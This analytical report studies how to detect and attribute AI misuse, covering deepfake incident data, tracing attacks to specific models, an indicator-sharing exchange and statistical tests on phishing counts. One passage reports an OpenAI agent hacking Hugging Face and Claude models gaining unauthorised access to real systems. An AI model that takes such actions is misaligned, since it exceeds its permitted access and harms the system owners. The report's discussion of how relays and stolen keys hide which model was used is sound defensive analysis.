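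The researchers used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents from time, stars and searches. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted numbers as excess risk and looked for breaks in it. They found the main break in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. For the next 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. They classified deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated.

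Stars are a weak measure of exposure. People can star a project without using it or make thousands of fakes without starring anything, and star counts leave out commercial services. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that the phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use. They add that no adjustment can fully separate a rise in deepfakes from greater vigilance during a period of AI hype. Early cases also got less coverage, and the method gives an academic demonstration the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud.

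The March 2022 date for the break is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different half-lives for the stars, the break fell in September 2021 or February 2022. They link it to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but they write in their appendix that Roop set off the "viral explosion" of 2023, which is too late to explain a change in March 2022.

The choice of exposure measure also affects the latest result. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the period from February to September 2025 had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the dataset. Yet the excess risk was almost back to its long-run mean, because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

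The finding that deepfakes became much more common in the news after 2022 still holds despite these problems. The paper's evidence about what reduced them is weaker. The paper credits a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a significant fall in risk, but the database averaged only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time. Comparing the three months before the policy with the three months after would therefore involve perhaps two incidents in total.

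### Expert judgement instead of automatic triggers

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models should inform a panel of experts and that no count should trigger a decision by itself. Their main evidence is that the automatic phases matched California's data poorly. Some phases were also sensitive to the choice of cut-off. For self-driving cars, a small change in one cut-off moved 26 of the 128 months between "mitigated" and "unmitigated". The rules also placed self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025 based on an estimated four incidents, although the paper's own forecast was for a return to about 0.8 a month.

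Experts can also use facts that a count leaves out. When the researchers read the incident reports, they set aside Tesla and concentrated on California. They identified three main changes: Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They also argue that a phase is useful only if someone can act on it. Regulators knew which company to contact after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can withdraw a deepfake tool once thousands of people have copied it.

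This shows that automatic triggers can fail, but it does not yet show that experts do better. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew the industry's history and had the official data. They also acknowledge that the changes they identified were changes in the mix of companies with cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. A fairer test would give the news-based incidents to several people who have not seen California's figures, ask each to date the changes in risk, and compare their answers with the official data.

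The February blog post is a warning for such a panel, because it was also an expert's judgement. The panel would need to publish its evidence, uncertainty and any disagreements, so that a reporter could not easily mistake its interpretation for a measurement.

### Attention seekers, hoaxes and real footage

Fraudsters and hackers generally try to stay hidden, but some influence operators want people to notice them. One of the three Russian campaigns in the single German entry is known as Operation Overload because its operators send their fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. Investigating takes up the fact-checkers' time, and a published fact-check can spread the fake to a new audience. The operators can also influence how many of their fakes enter the data by sending more of them. Fact-checkers could reduce this distortion by recording how they learned of each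 item, so that analysts could exclude those the operators sent.

Hoaxes are hard to classify because the people behind them may want only attention. Atherton's list includes fake videos of home intruders, which reportedly led to dozens of police call-outs in the Netherlands, and an apparently AI-made story about a missing boy scout, which may have done little beyond misleading people. The database generally excludes political satire, but an editor has to decide what counts as satire, so the total depends partly on how strict the editor is.

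People also dismiss real footage as AI-made. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Such claims may become more persuasive as fakes spread. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes Nate Persily of Stanford, who thinks AI is worsening a decline in trust that had already begun.

A false claim that a real photograph or video is AI-generated involves no misuse of a model, but a keyword search would probably count it, because the phrase "AI-generated" appears both in fact-checks that expose a fake and in those that defend a real photograph. Analysts should therefore count verdicts instead of keywords. They should also keep a separate series for real footage that someone has called fake, because that count could rise even if the number of deepfakes fell.

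### Scoring the five records

| Sensor | Latency | Noise | Access | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks: share of checked items judged AI-made | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Platform reports: removed networks said to use AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wesleyan: campaign ads made partly with AI | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Incident Database: incidents a month | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| OECD monitor: entries a month | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

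Wesleyan published its October figures four days after the period they covered, but its May and September releases were over three months apart. Wesleyan gets 2 for access because people can watch the ads, although its releases mainly give totals. The AI Incident Database gets 1 for latency despite a median delay of one day for recent deepfakes. It took four months of reports to capture nearly all of those deepfakes, and self-driving car incidents took longer.

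The two fastest records are also the easiest to manipulate. One person can make several fakes in an afternoon and send them to fact-checkers, and a press release about AI scams may become an OECD entry if a few news sites repeat it. Wesleyan's spending total would be much harder to inflate than its count of ads. Raising the count by a tenth would take only 22 cheap videos, provided the researchers noticed them, while raising the spending total by a tenth would cost almost $14 million.

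All five get 0 for noise as measures of misuse. The Wesleyan collection would be the easiest to improve, because its researchers could draw a random sample of all the ads that aired, have two people separately code each ad for AI use and deception, and publish how often the two disagreed. They would still miss hidden AI use, but they could estimate how many visible cases their usual search had missed.

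## Tracing outside signals back to a model

An outside record can show that someone used AI without showing whose model it was. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let anyone with a stolen password bypass two-factor authentication. The exploit script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so the analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped. They did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini, and they did not name another.

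Most AI markers are weak evidence of which model was used, because many models write tidy comments and polite emails, and attackers can edit the result. Some developers also train their models on the output of other models, which may make their writing more alike. Google Threat Intelligence Group found more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning. *Say Shibboleth* usually identified the right model by comparing writing, but only in staged attacks and on text that the decoy had requested.

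### Evidence that can identify a model

| Evidence | What it can identify | Strength | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name or service address in malware | The model or service that the program calls | Strong, unless the address belongs to a relay | Malware analysts |
| Access key in malware | The account that pays for the model | Strong, but the account may be stolen | Analysts have the key, the provider has the account |
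| Files seized from attackers | Their tools, settings and sometimes prompts | Strong if the files include dated prompts and answers | Police, response firms, researchers |
| Provider logs matched to an attack | The model and the session | Strongest when both records share a rare detail | The provider |
| Timing around a release | At best, a class of models | Weak alone | Anyone |

PROMPTSPY, a program that takes control of Android phones, can be linked to a specific model about as clearly as any malware can. Google Threat Intelligence Group found both the address of the Gemini service and the model name "gemini-2.5-flash-lite" in its code. The program sends the model a description of the screen and uses the answer to choose where to tap. Because this model is small and cheap, the code is evidence of AI misuse but not of frontier model misuse. The operators can also replace the access keys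 remotely, so the key in a captured copy may not be the one they used against a victim.

An address is less useful for identifying a model if it belongs to a relay. The same Google report describes a China-linked group using relay software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If malware contacted such a relay, analysts could see the relay's address, but not which model produced the response.

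Files taken from attackers can reveal much more, although they may list several models. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares software before and after a security fix, works out what the flaw was, then writes and runs an exploit. Investigators found a configuration file that showed users where to enter their access keys, and data from French websites on the attackers' server. The system combined frontier models with models that ran locally. To learn which model wrote a particular exploit, investigators would need a record of the request that produced it.

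Sellers' descriptions of criminal AI tools are poor evidence of which model the tools run on. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. An analyst who believed the advertisement would have attributed the misuse to an open-weight or custom model instead of a hosted model.

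### How Google matches Gemini logs to attacks

Google runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, so it can compare what a group asked Gemini with what the group later did. In late 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

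A shared list of obscure addresses is strong evidence that two records are linked, because an unrelated campaign would be very unlikely to hit every address by chance. But two groups could have worked from the same leaked list, so analysts also need evidence that the same people were behind both records.

A second match, involving the Chinese group Temp.HEX, is much weaker. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to research individuals, including some in Pakistan, and one of its campaigns soon included similar targets there. But Google saw no direct targeting as a result of the research, and a group with a long-standing interest in Pakistan could have chosen those targets without Gemini.

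Google calls such links "direct and indirect", but in its report it doesn't specify how much overlap counts as a match or how many suspicious Gemini accounts had no overlap. The examples therefore show that matching can work, but not what proportion of Gemini misuse leads to an attack.

Logs can also help rule out a model. Google believes Gemini had no part in the two-factor exploit, which leaves every other provider's models and every open-weight model as candidates. If the other large providers searched their logs for the same script and found nothing, an open-weight model would become more likely. However, an attacker could have split the work into requests too small to recognise.

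### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's investigations can start inside or outside the company. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation around a supposed expert institute in Israel. For *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026), investigators matched text and images from ChatGPT accounts to posts on X. An exact match like this is strong evidence. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports online activity "consistent with" tactics that a user had described, which is weaker evidence because other people may use the same tactics.

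The June report also concerns OpenAI's own business. One set of accounts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. A separate set, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy, had links to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI had an interest in presenting such criticism as foreign, although it reported that most of the posts got little or no engagement.

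A campaign can depend on a model without publishing much that the model wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Local employees, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, produced much of the centre's published research themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). A detector of AI-written text would have found little in that research. The internal reports supplied some of the missing evidence, but operators may exaggerate their success to a superior.

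Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. According to CyberInsider, the September 2026 report is based on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of attackers, and activity caught by Google's platform defences. This lets Google describe attacks that used other companies' models, but a rise in its cases could come from any of the three sources.

| Report | Main evidence for the case | From activity to publication |
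|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | ChatGPT output matched to posts on X | At least five months for the earliest posts |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Prompts and internal reports from banned accounts | Over four months for an action in May |
| Google, February 2026 | Gemini use matched to phishing targets | Six weeks to four and a half months |
| Google, September 2026 | An intrusion into a company's cloud systems | 10 to 23 weeks |
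| Google, November 2026 | Exploits for flaws patched on 21 October | Under four weeks |

The ranges reflect how loosely the reports date some events, for example as "Q2 2026". Google published its last five threat reports between 69 and 120 days apart, so an attack discovered just after one report might not appear in the next for months. Both companies can act on a case long before they publish it, for example by banning the accounts. OpenAI also shared indicators with industry partners after banning Russian-speaking malware developers. An outsider who relied only on the public reports would learn of most cases too late for decisions that must be made within days.

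### Anthropic's map of a year of misuse

A collection of cases can show what attackers ask a model to do, which individual stories cannot. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods attackers use. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics and 482 narrower techniques.

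| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers therefore used Claude mostly to prepare for attacks. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The score combines the user's apparent intent and skill (up to 35 points), the model's capacity to help (35) and the actual or potential damage (30). Claude itself graded the users' technical skill, but removing that component from the score barely changed the ranking.

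The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a higher share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't show that.

Selection affects all of these figures. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to map, so brief or well-disguised misuse is probably under-represented. The sample also excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch and people who used only open-weight models or other companies' models. The 6.5% figure may understate how often attackers use AI inside networks, because some may switch to a local model for that stage. The report counts each account as one "actor", but one group can have many accounts, and several groups can share one account.

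Because investigators of ordinary break-ins use the same catalogue, an analyst could check whether a technique that becomes more common in Claude accounts also becomes more common in victims' networks. But the techniques it lists are weak evidence of whether AI did the work. The Chinese espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools so that it could run much of the attack by itself, and the catalogue has no entry for that. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is also a weak indicator of an attacker's skill.

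### What timing can and can't show

Without logs or seized files, an analyst may still be able to use dates to infer what kind of model attackers used. Suppose the first model with a new ability is closed, meaning users can reach it only through its provider's service, and the ability appears in attacks a month later. If open-weight models take longer than a month to gain that ability, the attackers probably used a closed model.

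How far open-weight models lag depends on the ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's estimate is more relevant to a new way of exploiting software, and Raschka's to a general skill such as holding a convincing conversation.

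| Time from closed release to attack | New hacking ability | New general ability |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Points to a closed model | Points to a closed model |
| Four months | Points to a closed model | Open-weight models may have caught up |
| Eight months | Open-weight models may have caught up | Open-weight models may have caught up |

The table must list the date each attack happened. Otherwise, an attack in the second month that a provider reports in the seventh would appear to have happened after open-weight models caught up. Both estimates are also averages that may not hold for a particular task.

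The timing of a recent rise in exploited zero-days does almost nothing to link it to closed models without evidence that attackers used AI to find the flaws. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models would not yet have matched its hacking ability by August. That timing could suggest that attackers used Mythos or another closed model. However, the count includes zero-days found without AI, access to Mythos was limited at first, and the surge in bug reports began before Mythos was announced.

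How strongly an advanced attack points to a closed model depends on how easily attackers could have got the same result another way. As an invented example, suppose an analyst initially thinks closed and open-weight models are equally likely. If attackers had a 20% chance of managing an attack this advanced this early with a closed model, and a 2% chance with an open-weight one, the odds become ten to one in favour of a closed model, or about 91%. If better tools raise the open-weight figure to 10%, the odds fall to two to one, or about 67%. The analyst therefore needs to know what older models can do.

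A direct test would be more informative than an average gap. Researchers could rebuild the attack in an isolated environment and give the same tools to the best open-weight models available on the date it happened. The argument from timing would fail if any of these models succeeded and would be stronger if none did, although skilled attackers might get more out of the models than the researchers did. Neither result would show which closed model the attackers used, since several companies may release models with similar abilities within weeks of each other.

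### Where tracing breaks down

Stolen access hides who used a model more than it hides which model they used. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed password-like token, switched on AI services and requested more computing power. The provider's records could show which model ran, but the account holder would be the victim, not the attacker. This kind of access is bought and sold, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers regularly steal AI access keys from poorly secured tools. A warning system that treated account holders as attackers would therefore accuse some victims.

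Responsibility is harder to divide when an attack uses several models. OpenAI banned a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos, while the video company might see only an ordinary request. To avoid counting such a case once for each provider, a database should record it as one attack involving several models and state what each model did where that is known.

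The argument from timing can fail for unreleased models because some people have access before the public release date. Outside signals may also come from a developer's own tests. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A decoy server could correctly record such an intrusion as an AI attack even though no criminal had misused a model.

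Better tools for old models may be the most common source of error in tracing misuse to a model. Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around a model to matter more than the techniques they request from it. Otto reports that Google has seen attackers use free attack frameworks such as PentAGI. An improved framework could suddenly make many existing models more dangerous, and an analyst looking only at release dates would attribute the change to the newest model.

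### A workable exchange of indicators

Many of these problems persist because victims hold some of the evidence and providers hold the rest. Companies already share leads, such as the WhatsApp tip about the Cambodian scam network, but a warning system needs routine sharing that produces comparable numbers. The Global Signal Exchange is a useful precedent. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation launched it in 2024 so that organisations could share signals of online fraud, such as scam web addresses. It is meant to help members stop scams, so counting how often each model was involved would be a new task.

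An exchange for AI misuse could work in five steps:

1. Banks, mail companies and police send indicators from confirmed attacks, such as web addresses, access keys, payment details and passages of text, with the dates of the attacks.
2. An independent operator removes duplicates and groups the indicators by attack.
3. Each provider searches its logs for the relevant period and has staff review possible matches.
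4. The provider returns the number of matched attacks by model and month, without names or conversations.
5. The operator publishes combined figures and hides any count small enough to identify someone.

Exact matching would miss much of the misuse. A scammer may ask for a polite email without mentioning the web address they will add later, then change a few words before sending it. Providers should also compare the email's text with their models' past answers and accept close matches. They would have to search promptly, because a fraud victim may complain months after the first message, and the provider may have deleted the conversation by then.

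The main privacy risk is that someone could use the exchange to investigate an individual. For example, a government might submit a journalist's email address and wait for a match. Even totals can reveal a match. If a batch of 1,000 addresses produces 30 matches, and the same batch plus one address produces 31, the sender knows the extra address matched. The operator should require evidence of an attack for each indicator, refuse near-identical batches and keep a record of every search. Victims need protection too, since the best indicator in the UNC6418 case was a list of the group's intended targets.

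Two parties can compare their lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that finds the items the lists share without revealing the rest. This protects addresses better than just replacing them with hashes, the fingerprints that malware databases use, because anyone can hash a guessed address and see whether it matches. The technique works best for exact items such as access keys and web addresses. Passages of text would still need a trusted reviewer.

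Commercial interest is harder to deal with, because the company that searches most carefully will report the most matches and may look the least safe, while a careless one will look safe. Publishing a ranking based on raw counts would therefore reward poor searches. Each provider should publish its count alongside the share of known test cases it found, and all providers should report on the same day so that none can adjust its count after seeing a rival's.

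Independent auditors could supply the test cases. They might use test accounts to produce harmless imitation phishing, mix its indicators with the real ones, and add ordinary web addresses with no link to fraud. Suppose a provider finds 40% of the imitation attacks, wrongly matches 0.5% of the ordinary addresses, and reports matches for 3% of 2,000 real attacks. The correction for an imperfect detector then gives:

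**true share = (3% − 0.5%) / (40% − 0.5%) = 6.3%**

That is about 127 attacks instead of the 60 the provider reported. The estimate assumes criminals' accounts are as easy to find as the auditors' accounts, which is probably optimistic. Auditors should also inspect a random sample of the matches on the provider's premises, where they can read the conversations without taking copies.

Attacks that no provider matches would need their own category. The operator should not label them "open-weight", because they could also involve a provider outside the exchange, a missed account or no AI at all. If the providers' test results stayed steady, a growing share of unmatched attacks with strong AI markers would suggest that attackers were moving to models outside the exchange.

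## Testing whether a rise is real

If the share of attacks that no provider can match starts to grow, criminals may be moving to open-weight models, or the exchange may just have had an unusual month. The same doubt applies to every sensor described so far. An analyst can settle much of it by working through six steps:

1. Correct recent counts for reports that have not arrived yet.
2. Divide the count by exposure.
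3. Set a baseline from earlier periods.
4. Test whether the new figure is unusual compared with the baseline.
5. Look for the same change in a second stream.
6. Test other causes that could have produced it.

The order of the steps matters because the test in step 4 can fail to detect a rise if reports are missing. Someone who starts with step 6 can also find an explanation for almost any jump, including one due only to chance.

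### Estimating the reports still to come

Recent counts are usually too low because some victims and companies report late. Nowcasting estimates the full count from the reports that have already arrived. In the invented example below, 50% of fraud complaints arrive in the week of the scam, 30% the next week and 20% the week after.

| Week of the scam | Same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Received so far | Estimated total |
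|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Week 2 | 520 | 312 | 208 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Week 3 | 560 | 336 | Not yet in | 896 | 1,120 |
| Week 4 | 650 | Not yet in | Not yet in | 650 | 1,300 |

The last column comes from one division:

**estimated total = complaints received so far / share that normally arrives by this point**

For week 4, that is 650 / 0.5, or 1,300. A plot of the complaints received so far would show a steep decline, although scams had risen by 30% since week 1.

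The newest estimate is the least reliable. Each complaint received in week 4 counts as two in the estimate, so a chance variation of 50 complaints becomes an error of 100. A change in the reporting delay can cause a larger error. If a new online form let victims complain sooner, and 62.5% of complaints now arrived in the first week, the same 650 complaints would imply a total of only 1,040. Faster reporting would then explain the whole surge. Analysts should keep updating the shares and treat the latest week as provisional.

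### Choosing an exposure and a baseline

Dividing the number of attacks by exposure, meaning the number of opportunities to attack, shows whether attacks grew faster than opportunities. For phishing sites, one possible measure of exposure is the number of registered domain names. Interisle, a consultancy that studies phishing, takes this number from official registry reports, according to its *Research Methodology*. Other sources can give slightly different numbers. For December 2025, the company that runs .com reported 161 million names in its industry brief and 164.6 million in its registry report. This 2% gap hardly matters when phishing rises by a third, but it could hide a small change or create a false one.

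The baseline is the set of earlier periods that represents normal conditions. It should leave out the period under test, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the new figure. Ideally it covers several years, so that one unusual December does not set the standard for the next. If the collection method changed partway through, the analyst should start the baseline after the change or estimate its effect.

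### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart, a tool that factories use to spot faulty production, compares each new figure with a limit based on past variation:

**upper limit = baseline mean + 3 × standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how far the figures typically lie from their mean. If monthly figures were independent and followed a bell curve, ordinary variation would push one more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 months.

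The chart is good at catching sudden jumps but slow to notice a modest, lasting rise. If the true level went up by one standard deviation and stayed there, the chart would take about 44 months on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small excesses:

**new sum = the larger of 0 and (previous sum + z − k)**

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the new figure exceeds the baseline mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually 0.5. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, h, usually 4 or 5. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of quiet months cannot offset a later rise. With h at 4, a CUSUM would catch the same lasting rise in about eight months on average.

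### The jump in June 2026

The APWG's monthly counts of phishing sites provide real data for testing the control chart. From July 2025 to May 2026, the counts averaged 305,527, with a standard deviation of about 29,400. In June 2026 the APWG counted 425,808 sites, about 4.1 standard deviations above that average and well over the chart's limit of roughly 393,800. The earliest of the monthly counts come from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* (2025).

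| Month in 2026 | Phishing sites | Standard deviations above the mean | CUSUM (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 320,264 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| February | 329,625 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| March | 321,292 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| April | 325,934 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| May | 317,940 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| June | 425,808 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The CUSUM barely passes a threshold of 4 and does not reach 5, which is reasonable after a single high month. Another month like it would confirm that the rise is real.

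The "4.1" means little by itself. On a bell curve, chance would produce a month this high about once in 46,000 months, but this greatly understates the chance. Eleven months give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the usual correction for this raises the chance to about one in 700. High months also tend to follow other high months. The correlation between each month and the next is about 0.47, so the eleven months contain roughly as much information about the average as four independent ones. Treating them as four raises the chance to about one in 60, though this second correction is crude.

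The choice of baseline matters just as much. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025* and *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025) add six more months of data.

| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to May 2026 | 318,515 | 30,775 | 3.5 above |
| July 2025 to May 2026 | 305,527 | 29,410 | 4.1 above |
| January to May 2026 | 323,011 | 4,704 | 21.9 above |

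The first five months of 2026 happened to be very steady, so an analyst who used only those months would report a rise of 22 standard deviations.

Comparing the rise with earlier ones is simpler and more convincing. The count rose by 107,868 from May to June, and the largest monthly rise in the previous 16 months was 28,900, so chance is a poor explanation for the jump. June's total was less unusual than the rise. According to Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks*, the APWG counted 430,141 attacks in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. It counted 597,789 in April 2023.

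Late reports can't explain the rise, because any still missing when the APWG published in August would have pushed June higher. They might affect the comparison with June 2025. The APWG reported 1,130,393 phishing sites for the second quarter of 2025, but its monthly counts add up to only 1,050,031. If all the missing sites belonged to June 2025, that month would have been higher than June 2026. An error in the quarterly total seems more likely, because the APWG's later figure of 3.8 million for all of 2025 fits the monthly counts better. By the monthly counts, phishing in the second quarter of 2026 was 2% above the year before, whereas the published quarterly totals imply a fall of 5%.

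Exposure is harder to check. Growth in registered domain names could explain the rise only if their number had grown by a third in a month, which is implausible. But a better denominator would be the number of people and companies who send reports. The APWG described its membership as more than 2,200 organisations in both mid-2025 and mid-2026, but did not say how many submitted reports in a given month.

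### A second stream with a shared feed

Interisle also runs the Cybercrime Information Center, which combines phishing reports from several feeds. The Center's *Phishing Activity* shows that reports rose 43%, from 1,536,540 in February–April 2026 to 2,198,814 in May–July. After the Center grouped related reports into attacks, the number of attacks rose 41%.

The two streams are not independent, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the APWG's eCrime eXchange among the Center's sources, and Interisle lists the APWG's feed among the blocklists it uses. A burst of reports to the APWG could therefore raise both counts.

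The shared feed probably does not explain the whole increase. Even if the APWG had counted as many sites in July as in June, its total for May to July would have exceeded its total for February to April by about 193,000, while the Center's count of attacks rose by 421,785. The two organisations define attacks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the increase came through other feeds.

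The starting point is a bigger problem, because February to April was an unusually low period for the Center.

| Period | Center: reports | Center: attacks | APWG: sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | 1,917,635 | 1,354,536 | 1,066,482 |
| August–October 2025 | 2,016,654 | 1,298,579 | 810,462 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1,861,264 | 1,206,064 | 903,950 |
| February–April 2026 | 1,536,540 | 1,028,332 | 976,851 |
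| May–July 2026 | 2,198,814 | 1,450,117 | 743,748 in May and June |

The rise was only 15% in reports and 7% in attacks compared with the Cybercrime Information Center's figures for the same months of 2025. The two streams had also diverged, with attacks in the Center's data falling by 15% from November–January to February–April while the APWG's count rose by 8%.

The Cybercrime Information Center's collection may also have changed. It collected 3.9 million reports in the year to April 2025 and 7.3 million in the next, while the APWG's annual count rose by only about 1% between 2024 and 2025. According to CircleID's *Phishers exploit cybercrime supply chain despite availability of effective countermeasures* (2024), Interisle's 2024 study used four feeds. Its current list also includes SURBL, another source of phishing domains. The choice of feeds can greatly affect the count. For November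 2025, Interisle found 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer sources, found 28,076.

The Center could provide a much better check by recounting both periods with the same feeds, excluding the APWG's. Until then, its figures are modest evidence of a rise in reported phishing sites around June.

Streams that are more clearly separate do not show a rise. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the company detected 2.7 billion phishing emails in April and 2.4 billion in June. NCSC New Zealand's *Incidents and referrals* shows that phishing incidents affecting individuals fell 22%, from 359 in the first quarter to 281 in the second. In Japan, phishing reports fell for three months in a row after April, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026). In August they rose by 24.5% while the number of phishing addresses fell by 8%, so even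 two measures from the same organisation can move in opposite directions.

These figures are compatible with the APWG's, since criminals can set up more sites while sending fewer emails. They may also have reached victims in other ways. One APWG member found that phishing by text message rose by 40% from the first quarter to the second. But the evidence shows only that reports of phishing sites surged in June, since other kinds of phishing data often showed no surge.

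### Rival explanations for June

A change in reporting may well explain the rise. Mail systems had been blocking some of the emails that people forwarded to the APWG, so more reports would have got through if a large system relaxed its filter in June. The number of different email subject lines more than doubled that month, from 20,129 to 45,156, but this would fit either a relaxed filter or many new criminal campaigns. The APWG could tell which explanation is right by recounting only the sites submitted directly by members who reported in both months.

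A few large campaigns could also have produced much of the rise. In the APWG's data, the number of imitated brands grew by only 8% in June, while the number of sites grew by 34%. Over the quarter, half of the 941 brands appeared in five attacks or fewer, so those brands account for at most about 2,400 of more than a million sites. The Center similarly recorded 396,411 more phishing domains in May to July than in the previous three months, although the number of brands fell slightly. The number of domains that criminals had registered for phishing, rather than hacked, rose by 326,474.

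Criminals often buy such names in bulk. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies* reports that 37% of phishing domains in the year to April 2025 came from bulk registrations. Grouping related addresses only partly corrects for this. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* counts random-looking domains as one attack if they share a report date, a target and a feed, so one campaign that appeared in three feeds on ten different days could still count as 30 attacks. Counting each bulk purchase once would show how many separate decisions by criminals were behind the increase.

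Such a spike can pass quickly. Microsoft detected nearly 9 million business email compromise (BEC) attacks in April, more than double any month in the previous year, then 3.4 million in May. It attributes the surge to a small number of campaigns. A control chart would have been right to flag April, but the rise wasn't the start of a trend. Large campaigns also don't require AI. One in June used a standard Python email library and a commercial mailing service to reach more than 67,000 people in under three hours.

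Seasonal variation explains little of the rise. June was also the highest month of the second quarter in 2025, but it was only 4.5% above May. The same percentage increase in 2026 would account for about 14,400 of the 107,868 additional sites. One earlier year is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern, and one-off events need a separate check. For example, the men's football World Cup began on 11 June 2026, and fake ticket sites may have added to the total. Sorting the new sites by theme would show how many of them were ticket scams.

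Any proposed cause must also be big enough to explain the change. In March 2026, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools, and emails linked to it later fell by 92%. Microsoft's overall count fell by about 300 million emails between April and June, but Tycoon2FA accounted for only around 5 million of that drop, too little to explain the overall fall.

A new AI model could have contributed to the June rise by helping criminals build pages faster or run more campaigns at once. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview two months earlier, although access was limited at first. Neither the APWG nor the Center records whether criminals used AI, so their counts cannot test this. A test would need the share of new phishing pages with AI markers, counted by template, before and during June. If that share had stayed flat, AI would be an unlikely cause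 of the jump. A sharp increase would make AI a more plausible cause, though criminals might have replaced old templates with AI-made ones without running more campaigns. Even if a rise passes all six steps, AI may not have caused it.

### Comparing the periods before and after a release

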